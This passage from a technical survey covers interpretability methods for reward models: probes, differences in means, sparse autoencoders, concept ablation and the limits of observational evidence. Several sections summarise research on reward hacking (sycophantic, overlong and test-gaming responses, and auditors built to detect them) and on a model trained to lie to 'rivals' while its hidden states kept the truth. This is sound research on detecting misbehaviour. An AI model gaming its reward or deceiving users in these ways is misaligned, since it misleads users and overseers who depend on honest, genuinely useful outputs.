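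The difference in means and the logistic probe can be equally good at detecting concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts in two chat models from Google's Gemma-2 family, using 144 training examples per concept. The test sets included texts that used a related word in a different sense. The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the logistic probe 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914, so for many of these concepts the hidden states added little information beyond the text's vocabulary. However, the difference in means worked better than the logistic probe for steering the models' writing towards a concept.

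### Decoding a concept and comparing it with the reward head

A probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well a linear formula can decode the concept. Alignment with the reward head is a separate quantity, the cosine of the angle between the concept direction v and the weight vector w:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|).

A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on w, though reports on probing sometimes cite high accuracy as evidence that a concept affects the reward.

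The alignment between v and w depends on how the analyst computed v as well as on w itself. Suppose the reward head in the example above is w = (0, 1). Making a response long moves the hidden state by (1, 0), which has no effect on the score, and making it detailed adds 0.8 points. The difference in means and the least-squares probe both separate long responses from short ones perfectly, but their cosines with w are 0.33 and −0.6. An analyst using the difference in means would conclude that the model rewards length, while one using the probe would conclude that it penalises length.

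The cosine with the difference in means, d, is positive because of the mix of examples in the data. At the final hidden state, w·d equals the gap in average score between the two groups of examples, and the long responses here score higher because more of them are detailed. The cosine with the probe is negative because the probe's direction points partly away from detail. Balancing the data would bring the positive cosine to zero but leave the negative one at −0.6. A difference in means from well-matched pairs is therefore the safer choice for judging alignment.

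A cosine also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.05 may be more than chance. Random directions are a lenient baseline, though, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter baseline comes from shuffling the labels of the same examples many times and computing the cosine each time.

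Even a reliable cosine doesn't measure how far the concept moves the hidden state. If w has length one, a concept that moves the state by 30 units with a cosine of 0.05 changes the score by 1.5 points, while one that moves it by 2 units with a cosine of 0.4 changes the score by 0.8. Ranking the two by cosine would put the concept with the smaller effect on the score first.

### Features found without labels

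Probes need labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues applied to text embeddings, can find directions in hidden states without them. The autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list. The version in Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, computes

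z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc − θ)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and θ holds a threshold for each feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero features. The autoencoder has 16,384 features for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, so it can use a feature for something rare and leave it at zero the rest of the time.

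Each feature k has a direction vₖ in W_dec. At the final hidden state of a reward model, the score therefore splits into

r = Σ zₖ (w·vₖ) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant.

The score changes by w·vₖ points when feature k rises by one. The middle term is the part of the score that the features miss. It can be large even when ĥ is close to h overall, because training weights errors in all directions equally, while the score depends on only one direction. Zhang, Shi and colleagues go further in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* and build the reward model itself on such features.

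Sparse autoencoder features come without names, and naming them is a weak point of the method. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of these features, then used each feature to detect the concept in its description. The average AUROC was 0.695, far below the 0.942 for the difference in means. When they instead used the labelled training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the average rose to 0.917. So the autoencoders contained useful directions for most concepts, but the descriptions often identified the wrong ones.

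### What probes have found in reward models

The broadest set of probing results comes from MRMBench, a benchmark that Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built from existing human ratings. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training responses and 1,000 test responses for each. The reward model stays frozen while a linear classifier learns to predict the rating from the last token's final hidden state. An easy version has two labels per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version has three. On the easy version, five of the models had these accuracies, in percent:

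| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM, 8 billion parameters | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| FsfairX, 8 billion | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| GRM, 8 billion | 82.0 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
| RM-Gemma, 2 billion | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

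Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture all six dimensions at once. The differences in harmlessness are large enough to support some of this conclusion. In the complexity column, however, very different networks have accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, which is what one would expect if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and every probe had learned to always give that label. The repeated values for correctness, coherence and verbosity suggest the same explanation. The benchmark reports no accuracy for always guessing the most common label, so these columns may contain little information about the reward models.

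Some of the low scores are probably partly due to the probes themselves. With three labels, RM-Mistral scored 21.4% on coherence, which is worse than random guessing. Each probe was trained for only one pass over its data, about 75 to 115 updates, which may have been too few for some probes to fit.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's probe accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. They trained ten reward models that differed only in base model (two options) and amount of preference data (five options), then trained the same policy against each. On every dimension, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate against its starting point. But more data could easily improve all six probe accuracies and all the win rates together, so the result doesn't show that decoding a particular concept, such as verbosity, leads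 to better behaviour on that dimension.

The second method is meant to show which dimensions an individual score relies on. It measures the distance between a response's hidden state and the average hidden states for each dimension's labels, and treats a short distance as a sign of reliance. For instance, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies close to the averages for harmlessness. However, the distance counts movement in every direction equally, while the score changes only along w, so the refusal may be close because it shares a topic with the other examples.

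The distances seem useful for spotting unfamiliar responses. Ignoring responses far from all the averages during policy training gave a win rate of 62.5%, compared with about 57% for ordinary training and 54% for discarding the same number at random.

### Labelled outputs in ArmoRM

ArmoRM computes its score from 19 labelled objectives, but probing can still be useful because an output may not measure what its label names. Training a linear probe to predict the output cannot test this. The output is already a linear function of the final hidden state, so the probe will recover it whether or not the label is accurate. The test has to use ratings from outside the model.

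Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset contains human ratings of responses on five attributes. Among 200 pairs of responses whose ratings differed clearly in verbosity but little in anything else, ArmoRM's verbosity output was higher for the more verbose response 95% of the time. On similar pairs that differed in helpfulness, its helpfulness output was higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time. The verbosity output therefore seems to match its label, while the helpfulness output matches only partly.

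On 800 ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, the results look much worse. The verbosity output was higher for the response people preferred in only 39% of pairs, and the helpfulness output in 43%. The verbosity figure isn't evidence against the label, because people may have preferred the shorter answers. The helpfulness figure is harder to dismiss, although HH-RLHF mixes pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness.

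The outputs are also difficult to interpret one at a time. On the HH-RLHF responses, the helpfulness and correctness outputs had a rank correlation of 0.94. The angles between the outputs' weight vectors are a weak predictor of such overlaps, explaining only 28% of the variation in the correlations across all pairs of outputs. Two outputs with perpendicular weight vectors can still be correlated if the hidden states vary along both directions at once.

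### Do sycophancy and length share a region?

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines responses that earn high scores by exploiting a reward model. These were sycophantic responses, overlong responses, and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The team mapped the reward model's hidden states for these responses with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay close. The sycophantic and overlong responses occupied "nearly identical regions", and the code formed a cluster nearby. Beigi and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and verbosity exploit similar features of the reward model.

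The t-SNE map is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, and points that overlap on the map may be well separated in the original space. Code would probably form its own cluster in any case, because it looks so different from prose.

The paper has better evidence in a second experiment. The team trained an "auditor", a nonlinear classifier with 25 to 50 million parameters, to tell exploits from genuinely good responses using the hidden states. They then tested each auditor on the other exploits. The AUROCs were:

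| Auditor trained on | Tested on sycophancy | Tested on length | Tested on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An auditor trained only on sycophancy detected length exploits almost as well as one trained on length exploits. The hidden states for the two exploits clearly have something in common, but it need not be a shared representation of the two concepts. The responses may have been both sycophantic and long, since a policy trained only on the sycophancy task also increased its rate of length exploits from 8.1% to 35.2%. The genuine examples also came from a preference dataset, while trained policies wrote many of the exploits, so an auditor could have learned to distinguish these two sources.

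The relationship between sycophancy and verbosity also varies with the data. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, reports that the two behaviours occupy separate regions in one layer of a Qwen-3 model trained to show them. That model was a policy, so the result does not directly contradict the finding about reward models.

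### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn a labelling unrelated to how the network works. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 4,097 examples, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the labelling reflects how the network works.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this problem in probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If both accuracies are high, the probe's success on the real task may come more from its own capacity than from the network's representation of grammar.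 Linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with additional layers.

The closest equivalent in a reward model is to give each prompt a random label and test the probe on new responses to the same prompts. High accuracy would show that the probe can memorise topics. Testing on new prompts prevents the probe from relying on memorised topics, which answers much of the objection for linear probes. The concern is greater for a classifier as large as Beigi and colleagues' auditor.

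Another control is to run the same probe on the language model that the reward model was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that they inherit representations from their base models. If the probe is equally accurate on the base model, the concept was there before any reward training. The concept may still affect the score, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that reward training added it. MRMBench's baselines cannot serve as this control because its paper describes them as reward models trained on open preference data.

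### When two concepts coincide in the data

Control tasks don't help when a probe detects a real feature other than the intended one that happens to match the labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a simple example with language models. The system prompt contains a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The correct strategy is to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations gets identical labels whether it is meant to measure the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

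Reward training taught a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model to lie to every rival, but its hidden states still contained the true bit. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. A truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when tested on the same hidden states for rivals. The prescribed answer to rivals is the opposite of the true bit, so this probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

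The new probe also had twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. The truth was recoverable from the hidden states all along, but because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have been reading a stored copy.

Testing on new examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. In a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu compared two probes fitted under different versions of the instructions. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

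Labels based on reward can have a similar problem. Nagilla and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, trained an autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for these texts, and selected the features that best separated the two groups. The groups formed clean clusters on those features, but not on features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text.

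The team then looked for simpler explanations. A classifier that used only words and short phrases from the solutions had an AUROC of 0.84. Three structural cues (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the final answer was boxed) gave an AUROC of 0.70. Almost all the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete rather than how good its reasoning is.

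Completeness is clearly part of the explanation, but perhaps a smaller part than they suggest. The AUROC for the structural cues varied widely between subsets of the data, and removing words related to answers and structure barely affected the word-based classifier, so the two groups must differ in other vocabulary too. It is still hard to justify calling these features "good reasoning", because a classifier with no access to the hidden states can separate the groups almost as well.

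In a reward model, the score is the concept most likely to coincide with a probe's labels. Suppose an analyst fits a correctness probe to responses where the correct ones nearly always score higher. The reward head's vector w then predicts the labels well, and the probe's direction may lie close to w because of the choice of examples, whether or not the model represents correctness separately. To distinguish correctness from the score, the analyst needs correct responses with low scores and incorrect ones with high scores, preferably for the same prompts.

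## When regression and probes must agree, and when they can differ

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state, plus a constant. Regressing scores on an attribute can therefore be the same calculation as multiplying a concept direction by the reward head, done in a different order. If both methods use the same responses and controls, their results must match, so the match is not evidence about the model. The results can differ only when the methods use, for example, different responses, controls, kinds of probe or layers.

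Suppose, for example, that a reward model's final hidden state has two entries, h = (quality, length). Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the analyst's responses, and their correlation is 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. The reward head is w = (1, 0) with b = 0, so the score equals quality and length has no effect on it.

### One number computed twice

Let a be any attribute that the analyst has measured, and let Cov(h, a) be the vector that holds the covariance of each entry of h with a. The slope in a regression of the score on a alone is

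slope = Cov(r, a) / Var(a) = w·Cov(h, a) / Var(a).

The second step follows from r = w·h + b, because adding a constant does not change a covariance. In the example, Cov(h, length) = (0.5, 1), so the slope on length is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5.

For a yes/no attribute, the right-hand side becomes the difference in means. If a share p of the responses have the attribute, then Cov(h, a) = p(1 − p)d, where d is the difference in means, and Var(a) = p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) cancels:

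slope = w·d.

Suppose the analyst labels the longer half of the responses "long", and quality and length follow bell curves. The difference in means is then d = (0.80, 1.60), which points the same way as (0.5, 1), and long responses score 0.80 points higher on average. The analyst can compute this gap from the scores alone, or by averaging the hidden states in each half and multiplying the difference by w. The two results match on any finite sample, apart from rounding.

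The cosine between w and Cov(h, a) likewise always has the same sign as the slope. If a study finds a positive slope for length, then finds that the difference in means on the same responses aligns with the reward head, the second result adds no new evidence. Comparing the two numbers is still a useful test of the code. If they differ, the analyst may have read the wrong token or taken the hidden state before the network's final rescaling.

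The identity holds only if both calculations treat prompts the same way. A regression with a constant for each prompt corresponds to hidden states with each prompt's average subtracted. If the regression includes these constants but the difference in means pools all the prompts, the results can conflict. In the earlier example of coding answers and small talk, the regression gives a slope of zero, while the pooled difference in means includes the coding topic and aligns with w.

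The identity also requires a single w. ArmoRM's weight vector changes from prompt to prompt, so the identity holds within each prompt but need not hold for an average of its weight vectors across the dataset. Nadaf uses a stand-in for w, so a conflict between regression and alignment could come from the stand-in.

The hidden states contain information that the slope leaves out. The slope depends on only one combination of the entries of d. The other combinations describe how the concept moves the hidden state without affecting the score.

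### Adding controls

The same identity covers regressions with several attributes. To find the coefficient of length when quality is also in the regression, the analyst can first regress length on quality and keep the residual, which is the part of length that quality does not predict. The slope of the score on this residual equals the coefficient in the full regression. Economists know this as the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that their standard bias correction is an instance of it. If ã stands for an attribute minus its least-squares prediction from the other attributes, then

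coefficient of a = Cov(r, ã) / Var(ã) = w·Cov(h, ã) / Var(ã).

In the example, the residual is length − 0.5 × quality, which has a variance of 0.75. Its covariance with quality is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its covariance with length is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Dividing (0, 0.75) by 0.75 gives the direction (0, 1). Controlling for quality therefore changes the concept direction from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the reward head w, and the regression coefficient falls from 0.5 to w·(0, 1) = 0. Matched pairs have a similar effect by design, because quality no longer varies with length.

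With K attributes, these directions form the columns of a matrix B. Column k is the average shift in the hidden state when attribute k rises by one and the other measured attributes stay the same. The regression coefficients are then Bᵀw. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of such coefficients, linear reliance, also has this form if each attribute has mean zero.

Errors in the regression therefore carry over to the concept direction. In the earlier example, where the judge's quality ratings had a reliability of 0.6, length wrongly received 0.24 points in the regression. The matching concept direction is (0.24, 1), which still contains some quality and has a cosine of 0.23 with w. Examining the model's hidden states doesn't remove the error, because the analyst used the same flawed ratings to decide which states to compare.

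### Two directions for one concept

A least-squares probe does not follow this identity. Its direction is u = S⁻¹Cov(h, a), where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, u = (0, 1), because the second entry of h already is length and the best prediction of length ignores the first. The two directions lead to different conclusions about the same model:

| Direction for length | Vector | Cosine with w | Change in score from adding the vector once | Score after ablation |
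|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with length | (0.5, 1) | 0.447 | +0.5 | 0.8 × quality − 0.4 × length |
| Least-squares probe | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | quality |

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014. They called a vector like u a filter, because it extracts a signal from the measurements, and a vector like Cov(h, a) a pattern, because it describes how the measurements move with the signal. Adding the pattern (0.5, 1) to a hidden state raises length by one standard deviation and quality by half of one, which is how the two tend to rise together in the analyst's responses. The extra half point comes entirely from the increase in quality.

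The filter gives the right answer here only because quality and length happen to lie along perpendicular directions. In the earlier example, where length and detail overlapped, the least-squares probe had a cosine of −0.6 with the reward head although length had no effect on the score. The disagreement with the regression comes from comparing u with w, so an analyst who has only a probe can still recover the regression result by regressing the score on the probe's output, u·h. Here that output is length itself, so the slope is again 0.5.

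In practice the two directions are sometimes close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic probes with differences in means in a Llama and a Qwen language model. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in the two models. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower value in Qwen to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples, which makes the logistic boundary rotate to classify them better.

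A probe and a difference in means can point in similar directions but align differently with the reward head. If the difference in means is exactly perpendicular to w, a probe whose cosine with the difference in means is 0.80 can have a cosine with w anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. At 0.99, the range is still −0.14 to 0.14, which is much wider than chance would typically produce. A concept's alignment with the reward head is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which kind of direction they used.

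### Ablation that succeeds by construction

An analyst who suspects a bias may ablate the difference in means at the final hidden state and check that the gap in scores has gone. On the responses used to compute the direction, this check cannot fail. Let v = d/|d|. Ablation changes the gap between the two groups' average scores from w·d to

w·d − (w·v)(v·d).

Since w·v = w·d/|d| and v·d = |d|, the subtracted term equals w·d, so the gap is zero. This holds for any w, whether or not the model uses the concept.

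*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for erasing concepts, contains a general version of the result. Multiplying every hidden state h by a matrix P and adding a constant removes all linear information about a concept a exactly when P Cov(h, a) = 0. No linear function of the transformed states then covaries with the concept on those data, and this includes the reward head because it is linear.

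Other standard checks pass for the same reason. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe refitted to the erased data must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data, and conclude that this result is no evidence about new data. Lamparth and colleagues prove an equivalent result for corrections made from outside the model. Subtracting an attribute from the score in proportion to its coefficient makes the new coefficient zero on the audit distribution and leaves the other attributes' coefficients unchanged. They call the correction associational because it may not remove the attribute's causal contribution.

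The quality-length example shows how much damage a successful ablation can do. The direction (0.5, 1) has a length of about 1.118, so v = (0.447, 0.894) and w·v = 0.447. The ablated score is

quality − 0.447 × (0.447 × quality + 0.894 × length) = 0.8 × quality − 0.4 × length.

The new model's covariance with length is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0, so the slope on length is now zero. But among equally good answers, which the original model scored the same, the new one takes off 0.4 points for every standard deviation of length. If quality and length follow bell curves, the new model picks the better of two random responses 83% of the time, while the original always did. Subtracting 0.5 × length from the original score, as a regression on length alone would suggest, ranks responses exactly as the new model does.

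New responses can reveal the problem if the correlation between quality and length differs from that in the old ones. If this correlation is ρ in the new data, and quality and length each still have variance 1, the slope of the ablated score on length is 0.8ρ − 0.4. At ρ = 0.5, as in the old data, the slope is zero again, so more responses of the same kind would only check for sampling error. The slope is −0.4 for balanced responses (ρ = 0) and +0.24 at ρ = 0.8. A controlled rewrite that pads an answer without changing its quality would also reveal the penalty of 0.4.

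More generally, ablating a unit direction v changes the slope on any dataset to

new slope = old slope − (w·v) × (slope of v·h on a).

If the direction comes from one dataset and the slope from another, the two factors in the last term may not have the signs the analyst expects. For example, the larger Skywork model penalised padding in mathematics but favoured longer responses on RewardBench 2. It penalised padding, so a direction built from the padded answers has a negative w·v. If the longer responses in RewardBench 2 also lie further along that direction, removing it should make the positive slope steeper.

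### Uncorrelated with length, or indifferent to it?

A developer may want scores to be uncorrelated with length, or may want equally good responses to get equal scores at any length. When quality and length are correlated, no useful score of the form α × quality + γ × length can meet both aims. In the example, the covariance of such a score with length is 0.5α + γ, which must be zero to meet the first aim. The second aim requires γ = 0. Meeting both therefore requires α = 0, so the score would ignore quality as well as length.

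He and colleagues prove a similar result for erasing a sensitive attribute from shared data. If a yes/no task label and a yes/no sensitive attribute are associated, any version of the data that hides the attribute from linear formulas, both overall and among cases with the same task label, also loses the linear signal for the task. They tested this on image models, using 85 pairs of face attributes and a set of chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat that condition.

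After LEACE had removed the overall association, linear and nonlinear classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing only the differences within each diagnosis restored most of the task accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. The equivalent for the reward model is to ablate the direction (0, 1), which is length with quality held fixed. The score then equals quality, but its slope on length stays at 0.5, so an audit based on that slope would wrongly report that the ablation had failed.

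For real reward models, the choice of direction has large effects. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the reward head and leave the hidden states alone. Their formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C,

where C is the covariance of the hidden state with a learned measure of the attribute. At λ = 1 this is equivalent to ablating C from every hidden state. In the quality-length example it turns w from (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.4). The learned measure comes from a sparse autoencoder that the team trained to follow word counts, judgements of other attributes, and controlled rewrites.

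Across five reward models, a single edit along C raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three tests of bias. An edit along the autoencoder's direction for the same attribute raised it by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. C, which combines everything associated with the attribute, evidently captured far more of what drove the scores than the autoencoder's direction did.

These gains do not show whether the edits removed a bias or reversed it. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of pairs in which style and human preference conflict. The unedited models chose the preferred response in only 33% of these pairs, so they clearly had a problem with style. But a model that had begun to penalise the style even when responses were equally good would also gain accuracy on this test. Checking for such a reversal would require pairs of equally good responses in different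 styles.

Ablation that equalizes group means hides a concept only from linear formulas. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, that projecting out a direction or applying LEACE could leave information that a quadratic formula recovered. The reward head is linear and cannot use such information, but the nonlinear layers before it may use it to restore a concept that an analyst removed at an earlier layer.

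### Why observation does not settle an intervention's effect

Most audits are meant to find out whether the model uses a concept, which Fel and colleagues call reliance. In one of their examples, it is acceptable for a reward model to recognise agreement with the user, as long as it gives no extra reward for the agreement itself. Regression slopes, differences in means and probe weights all come from observing which hidden states and scores occur together, whereas an intervention creates a hidden state that may never have occurred.

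Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out what observation can establish about such an intervention. They define the effect to be predicted as follows. Let H be the network's hidden states, F(H) the output of interest, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds to H. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how sensitive the output is to a small change in each entry of H. The attribution of the intervention is

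α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)],

where E denotes the average over prompts. It is a first-order effect, which means that it treats the output as a straight line around each observed state. One backward pass through the network per prompt is enough to compute it.

Their first result is that observational data generally do not determine α. The reason is visible with two prompts. Let their hidden states be x₁ and x₂, and let v be a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂. For any number t, the function

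Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

gives the same outputs as F on both prompts. Every correlation, difference in means and probe fitted to those prompts is therefore the same as well. But adding εv to the hidden state has an effect that differs by εt between the two functions. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with any effect, positive or negative.

The same happens in the quality-length example if the two entries are perfectly correlated, with length always equal to quality. The formulas quality, length, and 2 × quality − length then fit the observed scores equally well. Under these formulas, adding one unit of length alone changes the score by 0, 1, and −1, respectively.

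In Guo and colleagues' data, typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the space spanned by the differences between observed states. This is partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. That left at most eleven prompts in a group, and the differences between eleven states span at most ten dimensions. An analyst of reward models can easily collect more responses than a hidden state has entries. The problem does not arise at the final hidden state, because anyone with the weights can read off w, which gives the exact effect of every edit. The result matters for analysts who have only scores and measured attributes, and for those who fit probes at earlier layers without computing gradients or intervening.

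### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Analysts often treat a probe's slope as a forecast: if the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the probe's reading, then an edit that raises the reading by one should add 0.5. Guo and colleagues call this forecast the probe-implied change, ρ. It is the average change that the edit makes to the reading, multiplied by the regression slope of the output on the reading. They prove that its error splits exactly into three terms:

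ρ − α = s + c − e.

The Stein residual, s, arises when the output is curved, because a regression slope summarises the output across widely separated states, while the gradient measures its sensitivity at each of them. The omitted-variable term, c, arises because the probe's reading is correlated with other parts of the hidden state that the edit doesn't change. The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more, or less, sensitive than average. This term is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time, but it can be large for ablation, which removes more from some hidden states than from others.

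The paper has a small example of each:

| Source of the error | Hidden state | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change ρ | Attribution α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two entries that are always equal | Second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

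The last example also shows a weakness of the attribution. Setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 in half the cases and by −1 in the other half, so the average change is −0.5. The probe is correct in this case, and the first-order calculation is off by a factor of two. Gradients give the effect of a small change exactly, but a full ablation can be a large change.

At a linear reward head, two of the three terms vanish. The output is a straight line in every direction, so the Stein residual is zero. The gradient is w for every response, so it cannot vary with the size of the edit, and the edit-gradient covariance is zero for ablation as well as steering. Only the omitted-variable term can remain. For an edit that adds a fixed vector m, it is

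c = w·(pattern − m),

where the pattern is the average shift in the whole hidden state that accompanies the edit's change in the probe's reading.

In the quality-length example, the probe measures length and the edit adds (0, 1). Among the observed responses, one extra unit of length comes with half a unit of quality, so the pattern is (0.5, 1). The probe-implied change is 0.5, but the true effect is 0. The omitted-variable term, w·(0.5, 0) = 0.5, accounts for the whole error. The regression slope on length fell by the same 0.5 when the analyst controlled for quality. At this layer, any disagreement between a regression slope and the effect of steering therefore always comes from other attributes that varied with the concept. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network lies between the edit and the score, so all three terms can be present.

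### How large the errors are in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the errors in four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma-2, and Llama-3.1-8B. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer on tasks such as recalling capital cities and adding numbers. The concepts were sparse autoencoder features from one layer of each network, and the probes read each feature's direction at the last token of the prompt.

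They first tested small steering edits. For each task, they took the ten features with the largest probe slopes and pushed the hidden state along each feature's direction by a quarter of a standard deviation. This gave 380 feature-task combinations. In all 380, the attribution had the same sign as the measured effect and was closer to it than the probe slope was. The typical probe slope was about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect, depending on the model, and probe slopes had the opposite sign to the attribution in 21% to 50% of cases.

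Some of these sign reversals could be noise in the estimated slopes, but the signs were also opposite in 22 of the 80 cases where both the slope and the attribution were statistically distinguishable from zero. Correlated features probably explain some of the reversals that noise does not. A rough calculation suggests that, for features selected by a statistical importance test, the directions of other active features could predict about 99% of the variation in a typical feature's reading. In the quality-length example, each entry predicts only 25% of the variation in the other.

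The team then ablated single features, which is a harder test because the edits are larger and differ between prompts. They set a feature to zero at every token except the first and compared the sign of the change with the predictions:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 93% | 17% |
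| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 35% |

The percentages cover only ablations that changed the output. The scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong, which helps make the probe's results look worse than guessing. Many features were active at earlier tokens but never at the last one, where the probe read them, so it predicted no change for them. Much of the probe's failure therefore comes from reading the wrong token rather than predicting the wrong direction.

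But the probes were still unreliable when they read the right places. When the team fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, nearly all the probes gave nonzero predictions. Depending on the model and the type of average, 16% to 54% of the predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution. The attribution was typically only 6% to 30% as large as the probe predicted.

Gradient attributions were also unreliable for large steering edits. When the edits reached five times a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution missed the measured effect by more than half of its own size for 65% to 74% of the features from the importance test. It was still closer to the measured effect than the probe slope was for at least 95% of them.

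These were language models probed at middle layers, where all three terms could have an effect. The probe ignores earlier tokens, but this does not matter at the last token's final hidden state, since the reward head reads nothing else. However, a reward model's middle layers work in much the same way as a language model's, so a probe slope from layer 20 of a reward model could be wrong for any of the reasons Guo and colleagues identify. The algebra for the final layer does not rule out these errors.

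### Reading the patterns

If the score has a nonzero slope on an attribute, the final hidden state must contain linear information about that attribute, because the score is a linear function of the hidden state and could itself serve as a probe. The best linear probe must therefore explain at least as much of the attribute's variance as the score does, which is the squared correlation between the score and the attribute. In the quality-length example, this minimum is 25%, but the best probe explains all of the variance.

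A weak correlation gives only a weak guarantee. Fein and colleagues found an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10 between length and score, which guarantees only that a probe can explain at least 1% of the variance in length. A probe that explained so little could easily look like a failure. So when an analyst finds a slope but cannot decode the attribute, the likely reasons are a weak relationship, a poorly fitted probe, or a probe that used different data or a different part of the network.

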